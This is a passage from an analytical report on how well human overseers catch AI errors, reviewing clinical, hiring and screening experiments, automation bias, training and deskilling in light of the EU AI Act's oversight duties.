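An authority or auditor could also assess oversight without measuring anyone's performance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* places possible methods on a scale from simple checklists to empirical tests. A checklist might cover whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training and whether the system has a stop button. Checklists are cheap and easy to apply but, like a file of training records, they are weak evidence that oversight works, because the hospital could tick all three boxes for the radiologist who raises the error rate from 2% to 5.7%.

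It is also unclear how long a checklist should be. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that one could add endless items about the overseer's skills or how long she may work without a break.

In an empirical test, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether the overseers detected errors, intervened when necessary and overrode outputs correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as two ways of explaining an output. Such tests provide direct evidence, but they require time, money and people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from one hospital may not hold in another, and a reliable conclusion about a design may take several studies.

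*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) supports the case for testing. Its 36 participants oversaw AI agents that produced code. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied considerably. An auditor who checked only that overseers were active and confident would have missed this.

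Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for instance by adding an empirical test if a checklist result is not clear enough. That would save money, but a clear result can still be wrong, as with the radiologist's three ticked boxes. Where errors could be severe, a small test with planted errors seems worthwhile even if the checklist is complete.

When to test is another difficulty, and the later version of the paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, lists it among the main complications. The model gives a reason to retest after any update that changes the system's error rate, including an improvement. If an update cut errors from 20% to 2%, the radiologist's interventions would go from helpful to harmful even if her *s* and *f* stayed the same.

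Fairness is hard to test by any method because there is no single correct answer to score an overseer against. Without concrete standards, businesses, especially small ones, may be unsure whether they comply, and almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. Langer, Lazar and Baum see a particular risk in audits that rely on justifications written afterwards, because an organisation can always claim it chose the best available option. A hospital could reduce that risk by deciding before the test what values of *s* and *f* it would accept for each kind of scan, and in which areas it would tell the radiologist not to intervene if she fell short.

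## Experiments with experts and AI systems that outperform them

A hospital can plant errors to test how well its own radiologist oversees one system. Researchers have tested larger groups of people with AI systems, but most of their experiments concern assistance, which is not quite the same as oversight. An assisted expert does the task herself and can consult the system, so it makes sense to compare her with an expert working alone. When an expert oversees a system, its output stands unless she intervenes, and it makes more sense to compare the final result with what the system would have achieved without her.

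Suppose a doctor scores 70% alone, the system scores 90% alone, and the doctor scores 80% with the system's help. The help raises her score by ten percentage points, but if her job is to oversee the system, the result is ten points lower than the system would have scored without her.

### The average across 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and paid online workers. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the system's input, much as the radiologist does.

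The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in average performance as a number of standard deviations, so readers can compare experiments that use different scoring methods.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
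| Combination against the AI system, where the system was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Combination against people, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

People usually did better with an AI system than without one. But when the system was better at the task than the people were, the two together did about half a standard deviation worse than the system alone.

One of the pooled studies shows the pattern clearly because the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks, spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds. On the reviews, online workers were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 percentage points worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was 17 points better than the AI alone.

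Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the system. This hypothesis fits the signal detection account and the argument that overseers need some task skill.

Nearly 98% of the variation between the results reflected real differences between the experiments, not chance, so the average does not mean that every less accurate overseer does harm. The type of task explained some of the variation. Combinations lost performance when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), as they do in most decisions about scans, loans or job applicants. Performance rose slightly when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but chance could explain this gain.

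The average also provides little evidence about overseers who intervene only where a system is known to be weak, because just three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work could have helped a lot or done harm.

AESIA recommends designs that help overseers interpret a system's reasoning, but in this meta-analysis neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference. The format of the advice may still matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that format had a large effect in a radiology experiment with language models. Compared with physicians who received no advice, those who received a standard answer were right 5 percentage points more often and those who received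 a list of possible diagnoses were right 2.5 points more often, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Doctors and language models

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested 50 US physicians for *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, alongside their normal resources, and the other half had only those resources. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps.

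The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a system that far outperformed them.

This is weak evidence about oversight, because the physicians had to question the chatbot themselves instead of being given a finished answer to approve or reject. Five of the 25 had never used a language model, whereas Goh and colleagues had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. The physicians may have done badly because they did not know how to use a chatbot, rather than because they misjudged its answers.

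Later trials gave some support to that explanation. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 clinicians used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised for collaboration on diagnoses. Clinicians who received the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who formed their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% without AI. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either combination. Better collaboration had closed much of the gap between the clinicians and the AI, but there was still no sign that the clinicians improved on the AI's performance.

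| Source | Task | People alone | People with the system | System alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Classifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 85% and 82% | 90% |

Another trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, asked 92 physicians what to do for patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, reports that the physicians with GPT-4 also took longer and did not automatically do better than GPT-4 alone.

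*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, later revised to include tests from 2026) is the most recent large experiment and used a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It recruited 101 general physicians and drew 100 cases from real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician wrote treatment plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The plans were scored using specialists' ratings of how much good or harm thousands of possible actions would do, with more weight given to severe errors.

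Physicians did better with access to AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out appropriate recommendations that GPT-5.4 had made. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had included these, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and the AI as they had used it, so the physicians had something to add. But the calculation assumes that they could have picked out the valuable recommendations, which they found difficult. Those who used GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case, so many may not have looked closely.

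Wu and colleagues also measured how the AI systems failed. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test or treatment. An overseer who checks only the system's recommendations will not catch these omissions. She needs task skill to think of the missing step herself.

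*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025), a study of eye disease, recorded what people did when they disagreed with an AI system. Trainees changed 75.4% of their first decisions and experts changed 42.6%. Of these changes, 70.4% corrected an error and 6.3% replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one. People who kept their first decision were more than five times as likely to be wrong as right. Of the decisions they kept, 19.5% were errors that the AI's suggestion could have corrected, and 3.5% were correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

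Two other recent studies show that doctors do better with AI than without it, but they don't show whether doctors improved on the AI's own advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of simulated consultations with AI and 65% without it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that clinicians treating real patients made about 13% fewer treatment errors with an AI tool.

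*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a smaller study, reports that when nine primary care physicians reviewed AI recommendations, the share of guideline recommendations they followed rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. They made very few harmful changes, and one correctly rejected the AI's advice to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. Overseers should catch such errors, but a single example does not show how often physicians would catch them.

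### Physicians who approve a system's draft

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, comes closer to oversight as the Act describes it. An AI system interviewed actors who played patients, but was not allowed to give them individual medical advice. It wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician with at least five years' experience then read the note and the conversation, made changes, and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up consultation.

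For comparison, less experienced physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same interviews under the same restrictions. Across 60 scenarios, the AI's drafts were better than those of both groups, and so were the final decisions after review. This shows that an overseer gets better results when she starts from a better draft, but not that her review improved the draft.

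When the physicians edited the AI's diagnoses, they lowered the quality more often than they raised it. This doesn't necessarily mean that they judged badly. If a draft already scores close to the maximum, even random edits would tend to lower its score. Vedadi and colleagues allow for an effect of this kind, known as regression to the mean. But a hospital whose system rarely errs would have the same problem in practice.

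The study is also a limited test of clinicians, because its designers built the process around the AI. They acknowledge that the process does not copy existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The overseer could also check the note against the whole conversation, which gave her more to work with than a radiologist who receives only a yes or no.

### Radiologists who saw a system's predictions

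The physicians in these trials were mostly learning about an AI system as they used it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prepared their participants more thoroughly. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the predictions of an image classifier published in 2019, the patient's clinical history, or both. The classifier used only the image. The researchers assessed the readings against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

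The system was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When participants saw its predictions, their assessments moved closer to those predictions but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average combines two opposite effects. The predictions helped the radiologists when the system was confident that a finding was absent, but made their assessments worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the system's evidence too little weight, about a quarter of what it would deserve if it were independent of their own. Second, they treated it as independent, although they and the system relied largely on the same image.

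Suppose the radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40%, and the system then gives 30%. If only 10% of patients have the disease, she may take the 30% as further evidence for it and raise her estimate. But the system has probably detected the same shadow, so she would be counting it twice. The system has probably also given the shadow less weight than she did, which is a reason to lower her estimate.

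These mistakes matter for the Act because the radiologists had a fair amount of system knowledge. Beforehand, they read about how the system was developed, how accurate it was on various findings and how it compared with radiologists. They also studied its output on 50 example X-rays, learned that it used only the image, and had to answer questions correctly before they could continue. These materials resemble what a provider might put in the instructions for use, but they didn't include guidance on which outputs to overrule.

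The experiment also supports the idea that a less accurate overseer can help where a system is known to be weak. Radiologists working alone did better than the system on cases where it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculated from their data that a hospital should give most cases either to the system alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If missing a disease is serious enough, radiologists would handle 51% of the cases. The division that minimises errors would also save $4.90 of the $10 in radiologists' time that a reading costs when radiologists read every case unaided.

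The experiment did not test this division of work, and radiologists might read X-rays differently if they knew they received only the difficult cases. The plan also relies on the system's confidence to identify the cases it might get wrong. If the system gave a wrong reading of an unusual X-ray with high confidence, no radiologist would see the image.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

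The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents AI systems from causing discrimination in hiring and lending (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to add up numbers for five minutes and to play a game in which they could return money to a lender. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans.

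The researchers then trained AI models to predict how each applicant had performed. A "generic" model used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" model left out both. It was less accurate, at 84.5% compared with about 91% for the generic model in both hiring and lending. The researchers had no separate test data, however, and warn that they may have overestimated how well the models would do on new applicants.

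Finally, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair model and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

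The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed their preference for women but not for Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and Italians.

They did not follow either model blindly. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more with it than without it. They overruled the AI often enough to lose much of its accuracy, but their overrides did not prevent its discrimination.

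Their own preferences explain part of this. Professionals who said they preferred a certain gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, with or without AI. In later interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

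In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these overseers had causal power and knew about the risk, but many lacked fitting intentions. Knowing more about the system would not have solved that, since the researchers had already told them about the model's main fault. But the researchers paid the professionals for performance, not fairness, so the experiment may show how people oversee a discriminatory system when their employer rewards them only for results. An employer who set a clear rule against discrimination might get different behaviour.

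The European Commission (2025) concluded in a summary of the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The results support the first claim well, but the evidence for the second is more mixed, because the professionals' own preferences had no more influence with AI than without it. Adding numbers and returning money in a game are also poor substitutes for doing a job or repaying a loan. According to Kaya and Bogers (2026), few studies compare the fairness of human, AI and combined hiring decisions.

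### Screening trials that divided the work

Trials of breast cancer screening have had better results. In European screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read the mammograms that the AI gave a risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings as they read.

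Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports the results for about 106,000 women:

| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

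Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the lighter workload did not clearly lead to more missed cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. However, as Sánchez points out, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm).

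Some of the apparent conflict between the studies comes from what they compared. MASAI had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone, so it shows that radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it, but not that they did better than the AI. Many of the less encouraging experiments also succeeded if the comparison is with people working without AI, since people in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis did much better with AI than without it.

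Data from Norway give a better idea of what each side contributes. The version of the AI used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so about one in eight of the cancers they found did not get the top score. The AI also gave its top score to 45% of the cancers that appeared between screenings, some of which an extra reader might have found earlier. Together, these figures suggest that the AI and the radiologists miss different cancers, in which case combining them can beat either alone. But some of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening, and a top score does not show where a cancer is.

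In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its risk score passed a set limit, the case went to a conference of radiologists even if neither reader had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading. Because the first two readers had not seen the AI's result, they could not double-count its evidence the way Agarwal and colleagues' participants did.

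Colonoscopy differs because the AI cannot do the examination alone. It marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor is looking. Sánchez reports that in a trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. As with a growth marked on a scan, the doctor can check a marked spot more easily than she can find one herself.

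MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD set the roles of the AI and the doctor in advance. MASAI used the AI to decide which mammograms warranted a second reader, and a radiologist still read every one. ScreenTrustCAD used it to send cases to a conference. The physicians with GPT-4 or GPT-5.4 had to decide in each case how to use the AI and how far to trust it. This difference probably explains some of the better results in the screening trials, but no trial tested its effect separately. The screening tasks were also narrower, and outperforming radiologists alone was an easier standard to meet.

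The trials suggest that the radiologist at the hospital with the scan reader should record her own reading of at least some scans before she sees the system's. A second radiologist could then settle any disagreements. The hospital would still need its own figures to find out whether this works better than the system alone.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of these experiments used written cases or past images, which lets researchers give many experts the same case but removes some of what an expert would know in practice. The physicians in Goh and colleagues' study could not talk to the patient or order tests. Agarwal and colleagues found that clinical history made radiologists more accurate, so experiments that leave out such information may underestimate what an overseer can add to a system that does not use it.

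The expert judgments that a study treats as correct can also be unreliable. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, physicians who rated the same records often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. Their agreement was 0.26, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A study with this much disagreement can still show a large average difference between two groups, but it can't reliably show whether a particular override was right.

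Few of the studies gave people detailed knowledge of how a system fails. The radiologists received average figures and examples, and the hiring and banking professionals learned about one important bias. This differs from telling an overseer that a system misses a fifth of the tumours in scarred lungs and letting her reverse its readings only for those patients. The poor average results are therefore good evidence against letting a less accurate expert overrule a system whenever she disagrees, but much weaker evidence against the kind of oversight that Article 14(4)(a) seems to presume.

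Rare failures are the largest gap in these experiments. Goh and colleagues deliberately left out extremely rare conditions and used only six cases. If a system fails in a particular way in one case out of 100, there is a 94% chance that six randomly chosen cases include no example of that failure. Wu and colleagues' 100 cases would have a 37% chance of including none, or a 90% chance if the failure occurred once in 1,000 cases. Even if one such case were included, only about two physicians would have seen it while using GPT-5.4.

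MASAI was large enough to include many rare cases, but its published totals do not include how often a radiologist recognised an unusual failure of the AI. An overseer who slightly lowers a system's average score could still be worth having if she prevents a rare disaster, and none of the averages can show whether she does. Researchers, like hospitals, could plant rare errors, but only of kinds that somebody has already thought of.

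## Whether training and practice keep overseers competent

Many of the experts in these experiments misjudged when to trust an AI system, and a hospital might respond by training its radiologist better. The literacy duty in Article 4 and the competence duty in Article 26(2) both assume that training works. But a radiologist who has learned how the scan reader fails must still recognise a failure on a given scan and act on her doubt. Automation bias can stop people from doing either, even when they know that the system makes mistakes.

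### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

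| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Final error rate if the system errs in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column applies the earlier formula for errors after oversight to these averages, using a 30% error rate for the system because 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. Only the very experienced radiologists would have improved on such a system, and only slightly. They resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others, which suggests that task skill protects against automation bias. But they still got more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions wrong.

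Sánchez cautions that a 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings, so the results don't show how large the effect is in routine screening. The experiment also compared readings with right and wrong suggestions, rather than readings with and without AI, so part of the gap comes from the help that the right suggestions gave.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include unaided readings. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed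 at 63.3%. Each share is based on only 30 readings, but the pattern matches the one in mammography.

Overseers may also miss what the system misses. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, so the size of the drop is uncertain. For the scan reader, such an effect would make the most harmful errors even harder to catch.

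People over-rely on human advisers too. In another experiment that Sánchez reports, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or from a human expert. A course on how AI works may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, because part of it comes from how doctors take advice when they are unsure.

### Physicians who had taken an AI course

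*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run from June to August 2025. The participants were 44 physicians practising in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

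Physicians given the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger loss among those who read the wrong advice. The researchers planted the errors, so it matters little here that GPT-4o is far behind current models.

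The trial shows that wrong advice still misled these physicians after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, no untrained physicians took part, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 25. To find out, researchers would have to give some trained and some untrained physicians sound advice, and give the rest of each group faulty advice. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a similar trial with 60 participants, also included no untrained physicians.

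The 2025 trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done without AI. It does not test the knowledge that Article 14(4)(a) seems to presume either. The course covered language models in general, and it could not have taught physicians about errors that a researcher later inserted by hand.

### Lessons tested against a control group

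The studies that did compare trained and untrained people involved school pupils, and their results were mixed. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned students in their last years of high school either to read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly, or to a control group. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted the wrong recommendations 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not reduce this rate. According to a University of Warwick summary, students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations than the control group did.

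In the earlier model's terms, the students rejected a larger share of right outputs but no larger share of wrong ones. An overseer who changed this way would be more suspicious but less useful, because the system would have to make errors more often before her interventions reduced them.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, they and a control group solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

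The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the control group. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on the quality of the prompt than the control group's did, and their final scores were modestly higher.

Practice may explain why the workshop worked and the text did not, but the studies differ in other ways. Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. The errors also came mostly from poor prompts, which the pupils could see and repair, whereas a radiologist who receives a wrong reading has no prompt to inspect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which reviews earlier research, reports that careful training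 can reduce inappropriate reliance on AI, but that literacy lessons have worked only for people with certain characteristics.

### Confidence as a guide to competence

Training may not help overseers recognize when a task is beyond their ability. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and had to consult ChatGPT on each one. They solved 12.98 problems on average but believed they had solved 16.50. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately.

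This is only a correlation, and nobody in the study received training, so it does not show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. The participants also rated their own AI literacy, and people who rate their knowledge generously may do the same with their test results. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* says the published version of the research covers two experiments with about 500 participants. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests there that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI.

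Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' reports of their own knowledge and habits did not reliably predict their behaviour or performance. A hospital that evaluates its course by asking radiologists whether they now feel able to oversee the scan reader would therefore learn little about whether they can do so.

### Aids that improve error detection and aids that change trust

An aid improves error detection only if it raises an overseer's sensitivity, which in signal detection theory is the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. An aid that merely makes her more or less ready to reject outputs has changed her trust in the system. Many studies measure only whether people follow wrong advice less often, which can happen either because they detect errors better or because they reject more outputs overall.

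The most encouraging trial tested warnings about individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 AI-trained physicians work on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. They put deliberate errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

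Because half of the recommendations were sound, the higher average suggests that the warnings did more than make physicians suspicious. But the trial tested the benchmark figure and the warnings together, so it does not show how much each contributed. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light.

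General appeals to be careful seem to help less. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau asked people to classify images with advice from an AI system that got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, their German research programme, reports that urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. This is a reason for caution in how Article 14(4)(b) is carried out, because telling the radiologist that people over-rely on machines does not help her see which readings to distrust.

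Making people decide before they see the AI's answer is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt people's quick acceptance of the AI's answer. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, these methods significantly reduce over-reliance but can also make people ignore more good advice. Deciding first may still help the radiologist if a second reader settles any disagreement between her and the system. Otherwise, she still has to decide whether to trust her own judgment or the system's.

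*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance on AI. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. Unlike an explanation, a source lets the user check a suggestion against something other than the AI's own account.

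In an experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people relied less on an AI's wrong answers when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. With the scan reader, a mark on the image could expose an error in this way if it sits on a rib that the radiologist recognises at once. A coloured map of the pixels that influenced the score may not help the radiologist spot the error, particularly since, according to Sánchez, different methods of explaining the same prediction can contradict each other.

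Task skill also matters. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors making decisions about tutoring followed wrong AI suggestions less often overall than lay participants did. But the groups did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasoning for its suggestion, so fluent reasoning may weaken the advantage of expertise.

People also learn from seeing a system fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people created diagrams with an AI system that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Those who saw more errors used the AI less, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. These results don't show whether people became better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

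A hospital could teach people where a system fails by giving them feedback on specific errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which people unknowingly work with outputs that have been altered to be incorrect and are then told whether they noticed. It outlines an experiment to test whether one or two drills reduce over-reliance but reports no results. The idea is plausible because drills give people practice in recognition as well as recall. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 55% of the largest planted errors but only 29% of the smallest, so a drill would need to include subtle mistakes. It should also require people to correct the errors, since the experts in that study often noticed an error but did not change their own rating.

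Dratsch has suggested through RSNA, a radiologists' society, that making users feel accountable for their decisions could reduce automation bias. Payment, a related form of motivation, had a limited effect in a study described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The study paired people with a model that was usually wrong on the questions. Participants answered 27% of the questions correctly without AI and 9% with it. Paying them for good answers raised their accuracy with AI only to 16%.

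### How less practice could weaken oversight

A well-trained radiologist may become less skilled after the hospital appoints her. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines AI-induced deskilling as the decline of existing clinical skills because automation has reduced independent practice. Once the AI scan reader marks the suspicious areas, the radiologist searches fewer images from scratch. She may then get worse at finding tumours unaided, and therefore at noticing when the system has missed one.

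In the earlier model, if lost skill lowers the share of wrong readings she reverses from 60% to 45%, while she still reverses 5% of right ones, the system error rate above which her oversight helps rises from 7.7% to 10%. With a system that errs in 9% of cases, the loss of skill alone would turn her oversight from slightly helpful to slightly harmful. As she becomes less accurate, she also has more reason to defer to the system, which leaves her with even less practice.

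Most of the direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for precancerous growths called adenomas. Sánchez describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection system. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The same 19 experienced doctors did 795 of these examinations in the first period and 648 in the second. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

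Budzyń and colleagues looked back at existing records rather than randomly assigning doctors or patients, so the second group of patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. The decline remained after they adjusted for some differences between the groups, but Sánchez points out that seasonal changes, other trends over time and differences between patients could still explain it. Three months of data from one country are also weak evidence of whether the loss lasts. And even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have paid less attention when it was off rather than lost the ability to see adenomas.

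A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
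|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

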